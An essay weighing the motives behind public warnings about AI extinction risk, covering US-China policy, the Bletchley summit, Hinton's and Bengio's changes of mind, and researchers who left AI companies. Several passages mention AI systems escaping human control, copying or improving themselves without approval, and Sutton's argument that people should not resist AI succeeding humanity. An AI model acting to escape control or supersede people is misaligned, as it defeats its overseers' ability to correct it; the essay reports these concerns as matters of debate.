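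China's conduct in the dialogue is weak evidence of either sincere concern or a plot. A hotline is inexpensive and doesn't require either country to delay a model. Its usefulness also depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call, as the investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The Chinese government does pursue its interests as a country that is behind in AI, but mainly by asking for access to technology. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, complained in September that some countries restrict others' access to advanced technology in the name of national security, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*. Easier access to chips would help China catch up whether or not American companies slowed down.

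Chinese officials also warn about AI. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen's article listed six main risks, including one to the security of the country's political regime. China's updated safety framework, published the same month, covers autonomous agents and the possibility of an AI system improving itself. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. Their concerns overlap only partly, however, since Amodei presumably doesn't count a threat to the Communist Party's rule as a safety problem.

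Countries that are behind in AI haven't always asked for caution. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for the developers of general-purpose models. France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which strict rules would also have covered.

### Export controls and the leading country

American restrictions on Chinese technology began before the public alarm about AI. A history from Fudan University in Shanghai describes how the first Trump administration restricted particular companies and transactions before large AI models existed. In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration went much further by limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

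Officials said that China could use the technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and violate human rights. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. In January 2025 the administration issued a rule extending the controls to much of the world and, for the first time, to the most powerful closed models. The White House justified the rule by saying that AI "in the wrong hands" could, for example, help build weapons of mass destruction.

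These arguments all concern what other people might do with AI. A government that wants to hold back a rival gains little from arguing that AI could escape human control, because an American system could escape too, which gives the leading country a reason to restrict itself. National interest therefore explains official warnings about China's use of AI much better than it explains researchers' warnings about extinction.

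Amodei combines arguments about national advantage and safety. He wants democracies to keep the largest possible lead over authoritarian countries, partly so that they can slow down without falling behind. This is coherent, since a country with a one-year lead could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. But an American patriot who didn't believe in existential risk would want the same lead. Amodei departs from a purely national strategy by also asking for limits on American companies, including his own. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a think tank, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the US also restricted China's access to computing power.

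The second Trump administration fits the leader's strategy more closely. It cancelled the January 2025 rule before companies had to comply. It cited national security for its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). Three months later, the president was calling the danger a hoax and refusing new limits at home.

US chip policy suggests that officials were mainly protecting a lead over China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced tighter rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. That week Trump suggested that the US could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports both). Older chips are less useful in a race but can still train dangerous models,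 so the policy makes more sense as a way to stay ahead than as protection against losing control of AI.

### Britain's summit at Bletchley Park

Britain is the clearest case of a government gaining standing from warnings about AI. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. That November he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

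The summit's results suited Britain as its host. The declaration did not require anyone to stop or delay anything, and Sunak had said the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate. Britain gained an AI Safety Institute, which Sunak called the world's first, and commissioned an international scientific report chaired by Bengio.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, after Hinton had left Google and both open letters had come out, so his government's plans can't have caused those warnings. He was responding to scientists and executives who had already made AI risk a public subject, and he then gave them a much larger audience.

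British officials had less to gain from the word "safety" once the American government turned against it. In February 2025, both countries refused to sign the final declaration at the next major AI summit, in Paris. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

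In July 2025, after its change of name, the British institute announced a £15 million research fund for keeping advanced AI systems under control. If British concern had been only a bid for prestige, the institute's work on losing control of AI should have ended by then. Diplomacy explains the new name better than it explains this spending, though public institutions often continue programmes after the original political reason has gone.

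Large countries can also convene international meetings. In July 2026 Xi opened a conference in Shanghai attended by the UN secretary-general and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. He said AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation" and objected to "overstretching" national security, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. Shared danger gave him a reason to host the meeting and to criticise American export controls there.

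### What governments gain by dismissing the danger

A government can also benefit strategically from saying that AI is safe. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He later expressed suspicion of companies that ask for regulation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

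Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, addressed an advertisement to Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War". Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Both men may believe what they said, but they also had money in AI companies that stricter rules could have hurt.

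Trump also has personal reasons to be optimistic. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the safety warnings as an attempt to deny him a place in history. The New Republic reports that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Neither these motives nor Amodei's shares in Anthropic show whether AI is dangerous or safe.

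In his "hoax" post, Trump asked, as a reason for suspicion, when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. But calling for such regulation is usually a sign of sincerity, and Trump's point is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture.

Even a government that believes the warnings may refuse to act on them. In an invented example, two countries each get 3 points if both slow down AI development and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. A government in this position has a reason to play down the danger so that voters don't demand that their country slow down alone. Its dismissals are therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. The example assumes that a race is survivable, since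 a government certain of disaster would have no reason to keep racing.

Suspicion of national motives can also become impossible to test. In *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state news agency Sputnik reports that Chinese experts think Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China.

### How a government could influence a researcher

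Governments can influence researchers through money, advisory posts, threats or patriotism. There seems to be no documented case of a government paying or ordering an independent scientist to warn about extinction, but there are public examples of weaker influence, both encouraging and discouraging such warnings.

The British institute's grants give academics a reason to study loss of control over AI, and give applicants some incentive to describe the problem as serious. WIRED reported in March 2025 that the US government had removed references to "AI safety" from its agreement with researchers who work with its AI institute. The new version asked them to help reduce "ideological bias" and strengthen the economy, which gave them a reason to talk about safety less.

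Hinton resisted such an incentive in the 1980s. He left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada, partly because he didn't want to take money from the Pentagon, which then paid for much American research on AI.

**Advisory posts.** In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". Two months later the British government chose him to lead the team that became the AI Safety Institute. Bengio had also warned in public before he became chair of the international report, so neither post can have created the concern. The posts did give both men more influence, and a government that mostly appoints worried people can make experts seem more united than they are.

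Trump ended his post about the conspiracy with a warning to "Traitors, and Leakers". He named no researchers, but the post came less than a week after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. An employee thinking of speaking out could reasonably have thought the warning applied to them. American political pressure in late 2026 therefore mostly discouraged warnings about AI.

Patriotism is harder to measure because it can influence researchers without anyone offering or threatening anything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous and that the US had to build it before China did. Both beliefs supported his demand for much tighter security at American laboratories, so the demand is weak evidence of which mattered more to him.

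### Scientists from rival countries who ask for the same limits

Some prominent scientists from the US and China have asked for limits on AI in every country, whereas national loyalty would lead them to ask for limits only on the other country. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and several Chinese scientists signed a statement proposing "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which would restrict laboratories in both countries.

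The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who gave up his US citizenship to become a Chinese citizen, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Both also co-authored Hinton and Bengio's 2024 paper on extreme risks. Yao seems unlikely to be serving American strategy, and a Chinese effort to slow only the US would not need a rule that also applied in China. The higher risk estimates that researchers educated in Asia gave anonymously also make it harder to treat the concern as an American invention.

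Opposed national interests therefore explain the joint demand poorly, but rival countries also share some interests. The US and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The US and China could likewise favour rules that preserved their advantage over everyone else. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a limit that required little sacrifice from either country. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes this agreement among its examples. MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to halt the race and has an interest in finding encouraging examples.

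The Beijing statement is also weaker evidence of independence than its list of names suggests. The Safe AI Forum, which helped organise the meeting, began as a project of FAR AI, a Californian non-profit that has taken money from Open Philanthropy. The scientists had met before and agreed on the text together. Their statement shows that people from rival countries could accept the same demand, but not that they reached it separately.

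Scientists in China may also be free to warn only when it suits the government. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, describes reprisals against Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised state surveillance, and says such criticism has become rare as a result. A Chinese scientist who thought the government's own AI projects were reckless might therefore keep quiet, while a call for international cooperation would repeat official policy. Mint notes that Chinese AI executives have generally not called for a slowdown. Limits on speech could explain this, though the executives may also be less worried or want to catch up.

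Some evidence suggests that Chinese experts do more than repeat official policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes an institute that experts set up to work on the risks of advanced AI, and says it faces substantial challenges in China. Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, has also discussed AI with Brookings, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Those discussions began more than four years before the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Still, the Chinese government could have stopped either project, so it must at least have tolerated both.

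An outsider should give more weight to a Chinese scientist's warning when it goes beyond official policy, for example by asking for a slowdown that the government has rejected. The same applies to an American official who urges limits on American companies while the president calls the danger a hoax.

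## Are older scientists warning in order to shape their legacy?

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google and began to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Journalists soon compared him with earlier inventors who had second thoughts. Fortune (2024) noted that Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, worried so much about his legacy that he founded the Nobel Prizes, one of which Hinton had just won. A critic could likewise attribute Hinton's warnings to concern for his legacy.

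This explanation covers several motives, which call for different evidence. A scientist may hope that people will remember his conscience as well as his invention. He may want to atone for work he now thinks harmful, or to make his work seem more important. Or retirement may have freed him to say what he already thought.

A wish for moral standing, atonement or importance could distort a scientist's belief by giving them a reason to find weak arguments convincing. Freedom to speak can explain why someone discloses a worry at 75 and not at 70, but it gives them no reason to have the worry, so it doesn't make the belief less credible.

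Retirement affects how much an outsider can learn from an expert's warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employed expert speaks out with probability 0.2 if the arguments for concern are good and 0.02 if they are bad. A retired expert has less to lose, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. The employee's warning is stronger evidence that the arguments are good, because it is 10 times as likely if they are good as if they are bad, compared with 6 times for the retired expert's warning. But the retired expert's silence is much stronger evidence that the arguments are bad, because it is 2.25 times as likely if they are bad as if they are good, compared with about 1.2 times for the employee's silence. An outsider who hears from worried retired scientists should also ask how many others are free to speak and have chosen not to.

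The best evidence for a legacy motive comes from Hinton himself. Zhao (2025) reports in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that Hinton's mission in life was to understand how the brain learns, and that he thinks he "sort of failed at that". At 77 he felt a bit old for research and saw his mission as warning people about AI. A critic could reasonably say that Hinton can no longer do the work that made him famous and is warning about AI to stay important.

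### Generativity and "Nobel disease"

In 1950, the psychologist Erik Erikson described a kinder version of this motive, which he called "generativity", an adult's concern to establish and guide the next generation. He considered it the main task of middle age. He thought that people in old age look back and ask whether their lives made sense.

Both Hinton and Bengio show signs of generativity, a concern for the generations that follow. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that his 20-month-old grandchild is very much on his mind when he thinks about the risks. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton says that he used half of his prize money to set up an award, named after his collaborator Terry Sejnowski, for young researchers with "crazy theories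 of how the brain works". He gave the other half to a Canadian organisation that works on safe drinking water in indigenous communities.

Generativity, the concern for younger generations, can explain why a scientist spends time on warnings, but it explains less well why he thinks AI is dangerous. A grandfather who thought AI was safe would have no reason to protect a child from it. However, fear for a child can lead someone to overestimate a danger, so generativity could still distort a scientist's judgement.

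A less flattering idea is "Nobel disease", an informal label for Nobel laureates who endorse strange theories outside their field. Common examples are Linus Pauling, a chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer, and Kary Mullis, who invented a method of copying DNA and later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

The evidence that winning a prize makes scientists more likely to voice strange opinions is very weak. People who use the label "Nobel disease" collect memorable cases and rarely count the hundreds of laureates who never said anything odd. They would also need to compare laureates with equally eminent scientists who never won, whose strange opinions get less publicity. The label also doesn't help separate good warnings from bad ones. Linus Pauling, one of the laureates it is applied to, also campaigned against atmospheric nuclear tests, and the health risks of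 fallout were real.

This explanation fits Hinton poorly. He began warning 17 months before he won the Nobel Prize, and his subject was the technology he had worked on for fifty years. It is fair to object to his forecasts on the grounds that building neural networks doesn't make someone an expert on their effects on society, but that objection applies equally to engineers of any age.

### Hinton's change of mind

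In 2015, when Hinton was 67, he met Nick Bostrom at a conference at the Royal Society in London. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton told him that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He was still gloomy about it, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

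The reporter then asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents and said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He has used almost the same comparison in his warnings since 2023. He had therefore accepted one of the main premises of those warnings eight years before he retired, while he still thought the danger was very far off.

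By May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton thought machines might become smarter than people within 20 years, or even five. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had previously ignored the existential threat. PaLM, a Google language model, had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny, and he had concluded that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence.

His main argument for this was that digital systems can share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in the strengths of its connections. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies, train each on different data, and combine the changes so that every copy gains what the others learned. People can't copy connections from one brain to another, so they have to explain things in words.

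Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, estimates that speech can carry 39 bits per second. At that rate, a person would need about 13,000 years to read out a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each. A data link carrying 100 gigabits per second could send them in under three minutes.

This argument supports Hinton's claim that digital systems could come to know far more than any person, but it doesn't show that they would be hostile or impossible to control. It also depends on computers being able to copy files, which they could do decades before 2023. Hinton had changed his mind about how much the copies could learn. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton thinks language models know a thousand times as much as a person despite having far fewer connections than a brain.

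Concern for legacy doesn't easily explain this timing. When Hinton received the Turing Award in 2019, at 71, he already had the age and honours that are supposed to prompt a warning, but he spoke out only four years later, after revising his forecast. Other researchers moved their forecasts earlier at about the same time, as the anonymous AI Impacts surveys show.

Hinton's estimate of the risk is less convincing than his reasons for concern. When Lazarus pressed him for a number, he loosely cited the philosopher Blaise Pascal for the idea that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should give each 50%. But the result depends on how a person lists the alternatives. If they are extinction, permanent loss of control without extinction, and neither, the same rule gives each a third.

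### Leaving Google

Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving Google, so the common account that he gave up his job to warn the world is too simple. He found technical work harder at 75 because he had trouble remembering the details. He wanted to praise Google's past conduct, and his praise would be more credible from outside the company. He also wanted to avoid the self-censorship that he thought inevitable in any organisation, even one that doesn't tell its staff what to say.

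In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had chosen the date so he could speak freely to a New York Times reporter on 1 May 2023. His departure is therefore weaker evidence of his sincerity than it first appears, because he gave up a job he was about to leave anyway.

Freedom to speak explains the date of his announcement well. It may also explain a small change in how he talks about Google. In 2023 he praised the company for behaving "very responsibly" by not releasing its chatbots. Two years later he still thought it had been fairly responsible, but added that it had held the chatbots back partly to protect its search business. Freedom to speak doesn't explain his concern, which he says developed shortly before he left.

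### Hinton's regrets

Hinton denies feeling the guilt that a wish to atone would require. In May 2023 the New York Times reported that part of him regretted his life's work, but he told Lazarus the same day, "I don't really have regrets." CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports him saying that he has no "guilty regret", by which he means regret for something a person knew was wrong at the time, but that he wishes he had thought about safety earlier. He sounded more troubled in January 2026. Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention* quotes him saying he was "very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff".

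These remarks are mostly compatible, since a person can be sad about the result of a decision that seemed right at the time. But in 2025 he told Zhao that while he was helping to develop AI he thought it would be mainly good and wasn't very aware of the risks. In 2015 he had told Bostrom that governments would terrorise people with it and that he kept going because discovery was so attractive. Although he may have been thinking in 2025 of his earlier decades in the field, and nobody should read too much into a conversation at the end of a conference, the later account makes him look more innocent.

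This is the best sign that Hinton's concern for his reputation influences what he says. But it is about what he knew in the past, not how dangerous AI is now. Someone could improve the story of his career without exaggerating the risk of extinction.

He shows little sign of wanting to exaggerate his own importance. He told Zhao that physics would have been delayed a long time without Newton or Einstein, but that AI would have arrived perhaps a week or two later without him. A critic might answer that this modesty also helps him by reducing his share of the blame. That is possible, but by that reasoning both boasting and modesty would count as evidence of a legacy motive.

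Age could make a forecaster careless in another way, since an old scientist may not live to see a prediction fail. In *Are We Doomed?*, Galchen (2024) describes Hinton cheerfully telling a University of Chicago class that he had timed his life perfectly and would "die before the end". But the range of five to 20 years that he gave in 2023 spans the ages of 80 to 95 for him, so he may well live to be held to account for part of it.

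### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio was 59 in the spring of 2023 and nowhere near retirement. In his essay, he describes changing his mind in stages. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book and understood the argument that superhuman AI might escape human control. But he thought such systems were decades to centuries away, and he still felt good about his work.

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying for years to build into neural networks. He suspected that its makers had used much the same design as before, with more computing power and data. This was evidence against his own published claim that important ingredients were still missing. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to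 between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio then signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. The timing matters for the legacy explanation because he had known the argument for about four years but acted only when he saw evidence that the danger was closer. But this is his own account, written after he had become a prominent campaigner, and people tend to remember their changes of mind as more orderly than they were.

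Most of the essay is about why it was difficult to acknowledge the risk. Bengio writes that scientists want to think of themselves as good people doing useful work, and that it is painful to consider that the work might be very destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments. He admits that he looked the other way himself and says that biases probably still affect his thinking.

If Bengio is right, concern for their legacy usually discourages scientists from warning. A pioneer who has spent forty years building a technology would presumably prefer people to remember it as a gift to humanity. In the anonymous surveys, researchers with long careers were somewhat less worried than newcomers, which fits his theory but may have other causes. Like the theories about his own motives, Bengio's theory doesn't show that anyone is wrong, and he sensibly asks both sides to examine their motives.

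### Did Bengio say that he regretted his life's work?

On 31 May 2023, the day after the statement on extinction, the BBC published an interview with Bengio titled *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. He said, "You could say I feel lost," and added that people had to keep going and encourage others to think with them. Many people have repeated a claim based on this interview, that Bengio regrets his life's work. The claim would support the atonement explanation if it were accurate, but the BBC used the word "regretted" only about Hinton.

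Other outlets soon made the claim stronger. The newsletter *The Batch* reported in *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* that Bengio had "expressed regret over his life's work". Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, based on the same interview, was titled *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*. By October 2026, Alexander was quoting the words "regretted his life's work" as if Bengio had said them.

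Bengio wrote in August 2023 that he had never made the statement in the BBC's headline. He said he had meant that the situation was emotionally challenging for someone who had built his identity around doing something useful for humanity. His denial is more convincing for the headline's phrase "life's work" than for the word "lost", which the BBC directly quotes him as saying.

He did come close to expressing regret. The BBC reports that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. He also compared the situation to climate change, saying it would have been better not to put so much carbon in the atmosphere. He seems to have wished he had set different priorities and to have been unsure what his work now meant. This is weaker than repentance, so it gives the atonement explanation little support.

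### Scientists of similar age who disagree

If age and eminence led scientists to warn about AI, most of the field's elderly pioneers would probably be warning about it. The table lists six well-known scientists in order of age.

| Scientist | Age in May 2023 | Position on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 75 | Warns about it |
| Andrew Barto | About 75 | Signed the statement on extinction |
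| Richard Sutton | About 65 | Rejects the warnings |
| Yann LeCun | 62 | Rejects the warnings |
| Stuart Russell | About 61 | Has warned since at least 2014 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 59 | Warns about it |

Of the six researchers, the two oldest and the two youngest warn about AI risk, while the two in the middle don't. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so he has as much of a legacy to protect as they do. Proto Thema's *Terrifying warning from the godfather of AI* (2024) quotes LeCun's view that AI "may actually save humanity from extinction". He also has commercial reasons to be optimistic, which makes him an imperfect comparison.

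In 2015, according to The New Yorker, Sutton gave powerful AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, which was much sooner than Hinton expected. So Sutton's reason for dismissing the risk isn't that he thinks powerful AI is far away. In a 2023 talk he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not resist it. His disagreement with Hinton is therefore partly about whether the outcome would be bad.

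Edward Feigenbaum, who won a Turing Award in 1994, told the same magazine in 2015, at 79, that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". Russell, by contrast, was in his early thirties when he asked in the first edition of his textbook what would happen if AI researchers succeeded, and about 52 when he joined Stephen Hawking in warning the public.

Six people can't show much about age. If age made no difference and four of the six warned, those four would be the oldest by chance one time in 15, so even a perfect pattern would have been only moderate evidence. The six are also not a random sample, because they are well known partly for their opinions. The table counts against the claim that old age and honours generally lead to warnings, but it can't show that Hinton in particular is free of the motive.

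Many people who warn are also far too young for this explanation to apply to them. Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano both left OpenAI at around 30, and Dario Amodei was 30 when he took part in the 2013 conversation about the dangers of superintelligence.

### Szilard, Rotblat and Berg

Scientists in other fields have warned about their own work, and several did so long before old age. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, aged 62, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, who was 35, read the remark in a newspaper and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The New Yorker reports that Russell tells this story to AI researchers as a warning against confident dismissals. It is only one example, and people rarely retell the many cases in which an eminent scientist correctly called something impossible.

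In 1939 Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed about how to treat the possibility of a chain reaction, which Fermi put at 10%. Szilard wrote, in a passage Bengio quotes, that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while he himself thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Both were being cautious, Fermi about what to claim and Szilard about what to do. Two scientists could therefore agree on the probability of an AI disaster and still disagree about whether to warn, without either having a hidden motive.

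Szilard was 41 when he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, but Germany never came close to building one. The American project that followed produced a bomb, and in July 1945 Szilard petitioned President Truman not to use it against Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb. He left in late 1944, at 36, after learning Germany had abandoned its attempt. He spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, more than fifty years after leaving the project, a slower route to recognition than most people would choose.

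Einstein fits the legacy explanation better than Rotblat does. In April 1955, a week before he died at 76, Einstein signed a manifesto warning that nuclear war could end the human race, and by then he regretted his letter to Roosevelt. An old man's conscience could explain his warning, but it would not explain why Rotblat signed the same manifesto at 46.

The biochemist Paul Berg warned of a possible harm that did not occur. In the early 1970s, in his mid-forties, he planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain kinds of gene-splicing. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most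 of the work with precautions that matched the risk.

No epidemic followed, and the US government began to relax its rules within a few years. The precautions may have helped. But when researchers later put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the DNA was much less infectious than the virus itself, which suggests that the danger had been small. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that it had been a mistake.

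Berg was in mid-career, delayed his own research and asked for limits that applied to himself. He would pass almost every test for sincerity, yet he probably overestimated the risk. A critic who thinks Hinton and Bengio are wrong could therefore make a better case by citing Berg than by using any theory about old age.

Closeness to the work fits these cases better than age does. Szilard, Rotblat and Berg saw the danger early because they understood the research or were doing it themselves. But closeness can't be the whole explanation, because LeCun and Sutton are just as close to AI and haven't given similar warnings.

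How soon scientists expect the technology to arrive also seems to matter. In 2009 a group of AI researchers met to discuss the future of their field at Asilomar, which their organiser had chosen because of the 1975 meeting there. They knew the work as well as anyone, but AI seemed remote, and The New Yorker reports that they preferred to focus on near-term concerns. Looking back in his Nobel Prize interview, Hinton said that most people don't think about the problem until it gets close.

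## Who pays for warning, and who gains by dismissing the risk?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon both left frontier companies at some expense and then warned the public about AI. How much this adds to their credibility depends on what each man gave up and what he could expect in return.

### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI paid many of its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. When they joined, they agreed to sign another document within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, including vested units, which they had already earned.

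Kelsey Piper of Vox saw the document. In the passage Willison quotes, she reports that it banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting the ban existed. She thought the equity at stake was probably worth millions of dollars for a typical departing employee.

Kokotajlo refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI, which put at risk equity that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He still could not reveal the company's secrets, because he was bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined. Someone who only wanted attention could have signed, kept the equity, and given interviews about the dangers of AI in general.

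After Piper published her report in May 2024, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign (*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). He also said he had not known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). If OpenAI kept Altman's promise, Kokotajlo lost no vested equity.

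That doesn't make Kokotajlo's refusal less credible, because he expected to lose the equity when he refused. He also couldn't have counted on the large audience he later won with AI 2027. One admirer suggested raising money to replace part of his loss, but only after he had left. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement gave people who left a strong financial reason not to criticise the company, so outsiders could infer little from their silence about whether they were worried.

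### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models, mostly at OpenAI. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes his posts on X. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they felt they had to win the race themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities.

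The former Anthropic researcher did not accuse the company of hiding a particular offence. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in International Business Times, reports that he told CNN current models posed no risk of extinction. He feared future systems that could improve themselves faster than people could supervise them. *Scoop*, an interview for Axios (Mills, 2026), reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors but expected the pressure to make companies cut corners.

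Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon told Mills that he had left after four. The value of his shares doesn't seem to be public, but in a hypothetical case, an employee with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would receive $500,000 at six months and nothing before then. Anthropic's shares began trading ten weeks after Coxon resigned, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). If he had wanted only fame and money, he could have waited until November and probably had both.

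Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, however. At a Stanford event on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro" (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*). A few days later, after people ridiculed him on social media, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

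The promise is weaker evidence of conviction than his departure from Anthropic, because he made it under pressure and has not named the recipients. He also hopes to work for a non-profit, perhaps in AI safety, so he could end up funding the field that employs him. But his shares gave him a reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI would be worth less if investors believed him. The shares therefore don't suggest that he exaggerated the danger.

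How much he gave up by leaving also depends on whether he can return. He told Reich that he might go back to an AI company, and that he wasn't sure he had been right to resign, since he might have done more good by staying to work on safety.

Coxon's posts spread very widely, but the published figures measure different things. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says his posts together reached more than 100 million people overnight, which probably confuses views with people. On the evening of 9 September, Mills reported more than 115 million views for the post announcing Coxon's resignation. Townhall later reported 165 million for the same post, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* gives more than 170 million for the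 whole thread. The post in which he said that AI could kill everyone had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. Evan Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, and they included company co-founders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, a hostile account, puts the number of signatories at 1,300.

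Once OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, their employees risked very little by signing it. Those who signed earlier took a greater risk, though signing alongside many others still gave them some protection. Signatures from staff at companies that did not endorse the letter would be better evidence of conviction.

The slowdown itself could be expensive for employees who own shares, but one signature hardly changes its chances. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $2 million, a slowdown would reduce their value by 20%, and one more signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000. The expected cost of signing is then $4.

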